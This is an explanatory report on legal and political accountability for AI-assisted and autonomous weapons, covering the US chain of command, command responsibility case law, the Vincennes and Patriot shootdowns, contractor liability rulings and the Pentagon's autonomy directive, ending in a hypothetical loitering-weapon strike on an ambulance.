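# Who answers for the use of force with AI weapons, and whether companies should have a say

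## How responsibility for military force is assigned

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery for targets, rank the results and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Private companies write much of this software, and some want a say in how soldiers use it. A strike that kills the wrong people therefore raises the questions of who answers for the deaths, what the supplier could have done, and whether it should have had the power to do it.

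Democracies assigned responsibility for military force through the chain of command long before AI. This line of authority runs from the head of government through ministers and commanders to the person who fires. Each person in it takes orders from those above and answers to them. Under the principle of civilian control, the elected officials and their appointees at the top direct the armed forces and answer to a legislature and to voters.

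### An order on its way down

Suppose a US president decides to destroy a missile battery on a coast in the Middle East. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Congress set the chain of command in the U.S. Code chapter on *Combatant commands*. Unless the president directs otherwise, the order goes from the president to the defence secretary, and then to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command uses forces from several services to run operations in one region, or in one field such as cyberspace. Central Command would carry out this strike. Its commander is a four-star officer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms.

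Congress left that commander to decide the rest of the chain of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress last updated in September 2026, describes the next layer, the service component commands. The navy's component in the region is US Naval Forces Central Command. From there the order would pass to a ship's captain and then to a sailor at a console, who would launch the missile.

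Some very senior people are outside this chain of command. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, may relay messages between the secretary and the combatant commanders, including an order to strike, but cannot give such an order because Congress gave the post no command authority. The heads of the army, navy and air force recruit, train and equip the forces, then hand them over to the combatant commands.

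Congress clearly defined the present chain of command in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, after failures in Iran and Beirut. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers of the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the marines' deployment to Beirut in 1983 blamed confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. The same history traces the chairman's lack of command authority to a debate after the Second World War. President Truman and others wanted the services to work more closely together, while others feared that a unified military would grow strong enough to threaten civilian control, so Congress created a joint staff of chiefs who advise but do not command.

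Commanders can sometimes use force without a specific order from the president. Standing rules of engagement set out in advance when a unit may fire, and a ship's captain who believes an attack is coming may fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The captain's authority still comes down the chain of command, but as a general permission, and the captain judges the particular target.

### Answerability on its way back up

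Suppose the missile hits a clinic. The combatant commander is responsible by statute to the president and the defence secretary for how the command performs its missions, so the first people to ask what happened are usually in the chain of command. A commander appoints an investigating officer, who reconstructs what each person knew and when. The commander can then do nothing, reprimand people, remove them from their posts or send them to a court-martial. The U.S. Code gives combatant commanders the power to suspend subordinates and convene courts-martial.

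The process tends to stop well short of a trial. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Central Command concluded that its personnel had mistaken the hospital for another building and that an unintended attack was not a war crime. It disciplined 16 service members, including a general, but nobody faced a court-martial. Those disciplined answered for the deaths to their own superiors, mostly through letters of reprimand and lost careers.

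Congress has authority over the military through its powers to declare war, make rules for the armed forces and fund them. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so the executive has to keep returning to ask for money. These powers are strong on paper, but they depend on what Congress can see, and the Congressional Research Service found no publicly accessible way for members to track directly what each combatant command spends. It also noted that in September 2026 the army and the navy both had acting secretaries. Neither secretary is in the chain of command for a strike order, but such vacancies leave fewer officials whom the Senate has vetted and can call back for questioning.

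Secrecy further limits what overseers can see. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compares six bodies that oversee secret or military activity in the United States, Britain, India, Germany, France and Australia. It finds that at most one of them could lawfully receive a notice within 72 hours of a government's decision to deploy an autonomous cyber weapon. The laws that give these bodies access to classified material often also keep particular current operations from them. The paper's leading American example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. By the paper's account, no congressional committee heard about it before its use. That claim relies on journalists' reconstructions, since no authorisation record is public, and the paper covers cyber operations, not missiles. The problem is still a general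 one, because a legislature cannot hold anyone to account for a decision it never learns of.

Voters are the final check on the use of force. They can remove a president or a congressional majority, but they judge one bad strike along with taxes, prices and everything else, and a president in a second term cannot run again. The threat of electoral defeat works mainly through elected leaders' subordinates, who want to avoid giving the opposition a scandal.

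### The person, the superior and the state

Political answerability is different from legal liability. Legal liability for one strike can fall on the person who fired or gave the order, on a superior who let subordinates commit crimes, and on the state itself. The law applies a different test to each, so one can be liable while the others are not.

The ordinary test of criminal guilt applies to the person who fires or gives the order, which is whether they committed or ordered the crime with the required state of mind. Obeying an order is no defence when the order was manifestly unlawful. The central war crime in this area is intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and a soldier who honestly mistook a clinic for a missile battery did not do that. Most mistaken strikes therefore lead to no criminal liability.

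Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish. The modern rule goes back to the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War and whose troops massacred civilians on a huge scale. An American military commission in Manila tried him in 1945 on the charge that he had failed in his duty to control them. The prosecution did not have to show that he had ordered the killings. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from his units. The commission sentenced him to death, and the army hanged him in February 1946, the same month that the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The majority held that the law of war obliges a commander to do what is in his power to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy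 dissented, objecting that nobody had even charged Yamashita with knowing of the crimes.

Murphy's objection shaped what came later, because it left lawyers to settle how much a commander must know. The fullest answer is in the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), in the Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*, its Article 28. To convict a military commander, a prosecutor must prove four things:

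1. The accused was the superior of the people who committed the crimes, either as a military commander or as someone "effectively acting as a military commander".
2. The accused had effective command or authority over them and control of them, which in practice means a real ability to stop or punish them.
3. The accused knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing them or were about to.
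4. The accused did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" that were open to him or her, whether to stop the crimes, to punish them or to hand the matter to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

The crimes must also have happened "as a result" of the failure. The Peace and Justice Initiative's *The Doctrine of Superior/Command Responsibility* records some doubt among courts and scholars about whether the doctrine in general requires this causal link, but describes the ICC's text as clear on this point.

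Civilian superiors face a less strict test than military commanders. The University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* reproduces the relevant paragraph, which covers a superior who knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A defence minister who never asked about crimes might therefore escape responsibility in a case where a general would not.

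The United States has not joined the ICC, so Article 28 binds American commanders only if the court has jurisdiction over them for another reason, such as a crime committed on a member's territory. Member states have put the article into national law unevenly. The Case Matrix Network found that at least 16 of the court's then 123 members had adopted all or many of the requirements for military commanders, and that at least 50 more had some provisions for punishing commanders. The underlying duties are broader than the ICC treaty. *Duty of commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, traces them to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which commanders must make sure that their troops know the law, prevent breaches of it and, where necessary, punish them.

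The case of Jean-Pierre Bemba showed how hard the fourth element is to prove. He led the MLC, a Congolese party with its own army, whose soldiers murdered, raped and looted in the neighbouring Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to the ICC appeal judgment, trial judges convicted him in March 2016 under the rule for military commanders. They sentenced him to 18 years, according to International Justice Monitor (2018). In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

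The ICC overturned Bemba's conviction on two grounds. The trial judges had convicted him of particular criminal acts outside the confirmed charges, and they had misjudged what he could have done as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country". According to the ICC's *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment* (2018), the conviction would seem to cover potentially every such crime by MLC soldiers across more than 600,000 square kilometres and over four and a half months. A passage reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) adds that judges may not fault a commander's measures merely because others carried them out badly. A commander who sets up an independent inquiry must not interfere with it.

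The two dissenting judges disagreed on both points. The ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Appeals Judgment in the Bemba case* (2018) explains that they thought the prosecutor had brought a deliberately broad case and the trial judges had been right about the measures. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* objects that the words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations of a commander, and that the majority expected too little. That criticism is reasonable, but the acquittal may protect a modern general less than it protected Bemba, because an officer with drone footage, message logs and a staff of lawyers could hardly claim that distance made an investigation impossible.

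AI causes more trouble for the third element, knowledge. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, the appeal judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to convict on negligence. They required information that had actually put the commander on notice of crimes, and knowing of some risk was not enough. Malik and colleagues see this as an obstacle to arguing that a commander who has read a system's test results "should have known" what it would do. The ICC's wording is broader, so the argument remains open there, but a system that acts in seconds may give no warning for anyone to ignore. A simpler problem is that command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine cannot form criminal intent. If no human formed it either, the commander has no crime to answer for. Some critics call the result a responsibility gap, a wrongful death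 for which no person can fairly be blamed.

State responsibility is the liability of a state, as distinct from any person, for unlawful acts of its armed forces, and it does not depend on anyone's guilt. Under Article 4 of the rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, is the conduct of the state. So, as Malik and colleagues argue, when a military command fields an autonomous system, it makes no difference to the state's responsibility who or what carried out the act. A much stricter test applies to private groups acting on a state's behalf. In a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that even paying for, equipping and choosing targets for a rebel force did not by itself make the rebels' acts those of the state. A government cannot use that test to avoid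 responsibility when its own forces used a company's software. State responsibility can lead to an apology, compensation or a promise to stop, but it does not send anyone to prison.

### Weapons that choose and software that proposes

The last human decision comes at different points in two kinds of military AI. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An older example is Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, a small drone with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for enemy radar signals. When it detects a signal of the right kind, it dives at the source and explodes.

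A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other feeds on one map and marks possible targets. An officer decides whether to attack them.

After a Harpy strike, an investigator can ask the crew why they thought every radar of that type in that area was a fair target. Nobody can explain why this particular radar was, because nobody decided that. Malik and colleagues describe a related problem in which authorisation and attack are so far apart in time that a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system went on to do. After a strike with decision-support software, someone has always approved the particular target, but how useful that person's explanation is depends on the conditions of the approval.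 An officer who had twenty seconds and saw only a marker on a map approved the target without exercising much judgement. The distinction between the two kinds of system can therefore be less clear in an operations room than in their definitions.

### Why contractors stand outside the chain

A vendor, meaning a private company that supplies AI models, software, cloud or communications services to armed forces, is not part of the chain of command from president to sailor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing, forbids agencies in *7.503 Policy* to use contracts for "inherently governmental functions". These include "the command of military forces", especially the leadership of personnel in combat roles. The government has since been rewriting the regulation in shorter form, and the new text, in *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the ban on contracting out "commanding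 military forces". The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation*, a memorandum to its buyers, put that version into use from February 2026. A separate Department of Defense policy on contractors in military operations contains the same prohibition.

Before the government issues a contract, an official must certify in writing that the contract hands over no inherently governmental function. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, that official should consider how far the circumstances restrict the "discretionary authority, decision-making responsibility, or accountability" of the government staff who will use the contractor's work. This test is also useful for targeting software, because officers who approve nearly everything a system proposes may be exercising little discretion. But the rule covers contracts for services, so arguably no one has to apply it when the military buys a model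 as a finished product.

The case for barring company executives from ordering or vetoing strikes is that nobody in the chain of command could hold them to account. A vendor's chief executive has taken no oath, has faced no Senate hearing, and answers to a board and shareholders. Military law can reach contractors who accompany troops in the field during an operation, but not an executive at headquarters, and US courts have largely shielded weapons makers from lawsuits over combat deaths. The ban does not oblige companies to sell, and it leaves open what terms they may ask for.

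### Five kinds of hold

In most cases, a vendor's influence over how its product is used falls well short of command. Public debate tends to conflate several forms of this influence, which differ in how closely they involve the vendor in an actual operation.

1. Refusing to sell. The company declines the work before there is a contract. No operation depends on it yet, and the military can look for another supplier. The refusal carries weight only if nobody else has anything as good.

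2. Limits in the contract. Most AI companies publish a usage policy, the written terms on what customers may and may not do with a product, and a company can try to write those terms into a military contract. The government sees them in advance and can refuse to sign. Once it has signed, the company has to find out about a breach before it can object, which is hard when the work is secret, and its remedies usually arrive after the event.

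3. Refusals built into the model. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, or add filters that block them. Nobody at the company looks at the particular request. An officer types an instruction and the software does not carry it out, whether or not the instruction was lawful. The company made the choice months earlier, for situations that it could only guess at.

4. Cutting off or changing a service in use. A missile is out of its maker's hands on delivery. A cloud account or a satellite link is not, because it runs on the company's own equipment, and the company can switch it off, restrict it to certain places or alter it with an update. If troops are relying on the service at that moment, the company's decision can settle whether their operation succeeds, even though no one there has given a soldier an order.

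5. A place in the chain of command. Here an order to strike would need the consent of someone at the company before it could go ahead. This is the only hold that amounts to command, and the one that the acquisition rules exclude. It would also carry a liability that the other four do not obviously bring. Because Article 28 applies to anyone who is effectively acting as a military commander, an executive who really controlled troops could face prosecution for their crimes as a general would, whatever the contract called the job.

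## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Armed forces relied on computers to track targets, and sometimes to fire at them, long before modern AI. Two of these older air defence systems contributed to killing people by mistake. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet in 2003.

### Iran Air Flight 655

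On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, where the US Navy was protecting oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq war. Iran Air Flight 655 took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas airport, which served both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a long-range radar with computers that track many aircraft at once and direct missiles at them. It gave the crew an aircraft's position, course, speed and height, but could not identify its type. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He could check the crew's memories against the ship's tapes, which had recorded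 the data on each console. The tapes showed that the aircraft climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitted a civilian code the whole way.

The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. In a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), aircraft transponders answer a radio query with a code. The sailor responsible for identification selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas. His equipment picked up replies from a zone that he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, but he left the zone over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may well have answered, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. He saw a code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. Another operator then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, so the Aegis display showed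 its track accurately but misidentified it because of the sailor's mistake.

The second error was about the aircraft's height. In the last minute a sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens could not display height in real time, so Captain Will Rogers depended on what people told him. His air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console. Fogarty had called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a man already convinced of an attack had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. According to the tapes, it did not reach that height until half a minute after the first missile struck, when it was falling.

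Rogers had little time to catch these errors. He was in the middle of a gun battle when he learned of the aircraft, three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers held fire past the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot. When an officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

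He had also asked his superior, the task force commander, to approve the attack. The commander agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. The commander had no live data link and knew only what the Vincennes had told him, so his approval was no check on the ship's mistake. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. Fogarty nevertheless found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the navy and recommended no discipline. He thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crist wanted to give the air warfare adviser a letter of censure for passing on information he had not verified. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that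 such letters are meant to be private lessons and that this one could hardly stay private. The defence secretary had it withdrawn. Rogers kept his command until 1989, and the navy later gave him the Legion of Merit for his service as commander.

When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the inquiry blamed the operators and not Aegis. In the end, the military did not formally blame the operators either. It judged Rogers by what he believed when he fired. That is a reasonable test for a captain defending his ship, but it left nobody to answer for how he came to believe it. Fogarty also recommended that the navy look at displaying height on the large screens and making the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft. In doing so, he came close to admitting that the equipment's design had contributed to the crew's mistakes.

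The public learned most of this only because of a detailed inquiry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had first said the aircraft was diving, flying at a warplane's speed and outside its usual corridor. Fogarty contradicted him on all three points.

President Reagan expressed deep regret, but the United States never formally apologised. Iran sued it at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, so no court decided whether the United States bore state responsibility for the deaths. The United States agreed to pay the families of the 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was ex gratia, meaning the United States accepted no legal duty to make it.

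### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is an air defence system made by the American company Raytheon. As MIT Technology Review explained, its computers track and classify objects in the air and show the results to the crew as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless someone stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

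During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It had no role against aircraft, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A friendly jet was in danger mainly if the software mistook it for a missile, which happened twice. In March, a battery's computer classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. In April, another battery's system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the launch killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ on whether anyone approved that launch. In one, an officer ordered only that the launchers be made ready, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired by itself.

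The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined the Patriot's record in the war. Its task force considered the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. But it noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. At that ratio, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone on the coalition's side.

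The task force identified three failings. The military's IFF equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Air defence units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the army had trained crews to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow, but did not suit skies full of friendly aircraft. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had also "atrophied" after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles.

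The task force recommended giving operators more control. The Vincennes shootdown is a reason not to expect too much from that change alone, because the ship's crew had full control and overrode correct data. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado made the opposite mistake by accepting an incorrect classification. Both crews lacked a way to test a conclusion in the minute they had.

Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. It said the Patriot crew had fired "in perceived self-defense in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement" (quoted in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report). The U.S. Army (2004) later expressed regret for the three deaths and announced changes to the Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. There is no public record of the Army disciplining anyone for either shootdown. Command responsibility did not apply in any of these cases because investigators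 had found mistakes rather than crimes.

### Whether the makers answered

Relatives of some of the passengers on Flight 655 sued the US government for negligence and the companies that had helped build Aegis, including General Electric and RCA, for design defects. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The claim against the government failed because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, preserves the government's immunity for "combatant activities" in "time of war". The judges held that this exception covered an undeclared naval conflict. They reasoned that Congress had not wanted sailors to worry about lawsuits in battle, and that it made little sense to compensate only the few of a war's many innocent victims who were killed by negligence rather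 than deliberate violence. They considered it irrelevant how carefully the crew had acted, "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb", and where the ship was. The crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but the judges noted that government lawyers had since told the International Court of Justice that it was in Iranian waters.

The companies had no immunity of their own, but the court dismissed the claim against them because it reasoned that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care in combat to the people the military directs force against. A lawsuit against the companies would have created that duty indirectly. The judges therefore never examined whether the Aegis displays were badly designed. Their reasoning is persuasive when applied to sailors under fire, but less so when applied to engineers who had years to design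 the displays.

*Koohi* drew on a defence that the Supreme Court had created six days before the Vincennes fired. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot sued the maker of his son's helicopter. The pilot had drowned after a crash, and the father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, whereas the government's contract required it to open outwards. The justices held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

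1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about any dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

The first two rest on the idea that the government chose the design, and that a court should not punish a company for carrying it out. Without the third, a company would do better to keep quiet about a known danger, because it would lose nothing by doing so and a warning might lose it the contract.

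Lower courts then extended this protection well beyond equipment. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), a federal appeals court in Washington threw out claims by former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq against companies that supplied interrogators and interpreters. It held that nobody could bring such claims against a contractor taking part in combat operations under military command. In a petition published by the Center for Constitutional Rights, the detainees' lawyers argued that the judges had failed to follow *Boyle*. Another appeals court adopted the same rule, which lawyers called battlefield preemption.

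In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected broad protection from lawsuits for military contractors by six votes to three. Winston Hencely, a soldier, had sued Fluor, which provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, after he was badly injured confronting a suicide bomber there in 2016. The bomber was a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor, and the army's investigation put most of the blame on Fluor's lax supervision. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law protects a contractor when it did what the government had ordered or authorised, but that Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. The government had asked the court to extend protection to combat-related work within the scope of a contract. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that contractors would reconsider their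 prices and the risks they take on.

None of these cases concerned AI, but they suggest that *Boyle* would give a vendor little protection for software it designed itself. Thomas repeated that the defence generally does not apply to a stock model, or where the specifications do not address the alleged defect. He cited *Boyle*'s example of an air-conditioning unit for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. Buying an AI model is often similar, because the military specifies what the software should do and the vendor chooses the training data and methods, sometimes for a product it also sells to ordinary businesses. The vendor would be in a better position if officials had examined and approved the particular feature, such as the confidence level the software must reach before it marks an object as a target. Even then, the vendor would have to disclose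 what it knew, and would lose the defence if, for example, it had not told the government about tests in which the software confused ambulances with troop carriers.

A vendor that loses the defence could still win the case by arguing that an officer approved the strike, so the death resulted from the military's own decision, which *Hencely* still protects. That argument is stronger for a decision-support system than for an autonomous weapon. Foreign civilians would still face *Koohi*'s holding that a supplier owes them no duty of care. That holding may be open to challenge, because the Supreme Court rejected much of the reasoning that courts had built on the combat exception, but a challenge could well fail. An ex gratia payment remains the most likely outcome for these civilians' families, unless governments adopt one of the proposals for no-fault compensation.

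American soldiers probably have the best chance of winning a suit against a vendor. They generally cannot sue their own government for injuries in service, but they are not the targets of its force, and a soldier brought *Hencely*. This matters for vendors that want a say in how the military uses their products, because the more a product's behaviour reflects the company's own choices, the harder it is to present that behaviour as the government's decision. If a vendor trained a model to refuse certain requests and it refused one from troops under attack, their families could argue that no officer had ordered or authorised the refusal.

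## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, published an annotated copy of the new text. The new directive grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), but Garamone's official article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described its core as unchanged.

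The directive sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. It binds the department's own people and is not a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Since the end of 2023, the law has required the defence secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

### What the directive requires of people

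The central rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In an August 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. Nobody has to steer the weapon or pull a trigger for each target. A crew can satisfy the rule by deciding when, where and why to launch a Harpy drone at a stretch of coast, even though none of them picks the radar it hits.

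This flexibility is practical because a crew using a gun to shoot down incoming missiles has no time for the deliberation that a drone hunting for trucks allows. But after a bad strike, an investigator has no fixed standard for measuring how much judgment the crew exercised.

The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. In one strike, a colonel might approve the weapon's release, a captain might run the mission and a sergeant might operate the controls. All three have the same duty, and the directive does not divide the blame among them if something goes wrong. The heads of the combatant commands must also limit each weapon to the uses for which officials tested and approved it. For example, a commander could not use a system approved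 only for shooting down missiles to attack vehicles.

Some of the design rules address problems that the Vincennes and Patriot crews had. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The military must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again when the software changes. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input.

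The directive's definition of failure includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines, as well as coding mistakes and enemy jamming. That is wiser than choosing between blaming the men and blaming the machine, as happened after the Vincennes shootdown. But under the definition, minimising failure means reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, so the department accepts that some will happen.

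### Approval, exemptions and the waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. By then, testers must have shown that the weapon works under realistic conditions and that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour. A full legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service must also be in place. A later version with substantially different algorithms,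 targets or operating environments must go through both reviews again.

A working group advises the three officials, and its members must all be federal employees or active-duty service members. A vendor therefore cannot join, although the officials may depend heavily on what it tells them about its product. The directive gives the officials some leverage by requiring technology and data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. A company that wants to keep its training data secret could find this requirement hard to meet.

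Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though not the rules on testing and care:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. A weapon that searches for one is autonomous.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by firing at equipment and not at people.
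3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably belong in the second group, so the kind of system that killed three allied airmen in 2003 could enter service without the three officials' signatures.

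The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The exclusion of non-weapons matters more for current targeting, because the directive does not cover a decision-support system such as Maven unless it counts as part of a weapon. Even then, an officer still selects the targets, so the combination is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

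The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials asks. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since required the department to report any waiver, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. It cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the original policy's first seven years. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Nobody may have proposed a weapon that needed the review, or the reviews may have been secret. Human Rights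 Watch also noted that it is unclear who decides whether a weapon needs a review. The annual reports may help the committees that receive them, but they inform outsiders only if someone publishes them.

### Pressure to change the policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained it and reported, in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (published by NDTV), that it describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's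 AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future.

The doctrine does not replace Directive 3000.09, but the directive may be changing. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum from the same month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The 2023 text is the last version known to have been in force.

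### The ambulance

In a hypothetical case, a colonel learns that an enemy unit has hidden rocket launchers in a valley. She authorises a loitering weapon, which circles and searches for targets like the Harpy, and limits it to an area five kilometres by five for 90 minutes. A captain directs the mission and a sergeant launches the weapon, whose software looks for launcher trucks. The valley road is empty at first, but after 70 minutes an ambulance drives in to collect a wounded farmer. The enemy has jammed the video link, so nobody is watching when the software classifies the ambulance as a launcher and the weapon dives, killing everyone inside.

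The directive calls this an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or things that the commander and operators did not intend to target. The weapon stayed within its time and area limits, as the rules require. It needed the senior review because it searched for a type of target and was not defending anything. An investigator would check whether the three officials had approved the weapon for roads that civilians use, whether the testers had shown it ambulances, and whether anyone had changed the software since. A failure on any of these points would lead to an identifiable person who neglected a duty. Otherwise, the investigator would be left with an error that the department had already accepted as possible.

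Command responsibility works poorly here. Its first two elements hold for the captain and the sergeant, since the colonel was their superior and could have stopped or punished them. The weapon meets neither element, because a subordinate in Article 28 of the ICC treaty is a person and the colonel could not have called the weapon back after the launch.

The doctrine then does not apply, because no subordinate committed a crime. The captain and the sergeant believed they were attacking rocket launchers, so neither intended to attack an ambulance, and the weapon cannot intend anything.

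The knowledge element would be hard to establish even if there had been a crime. No ambulance was in the valley when the colonel gave her approval, and she heard of one only after it had been destroyed. She might have known from a test report that the software mistakes one large van in 200 for a launcher, but knowing that error rate would not have meant she knew of a crime.

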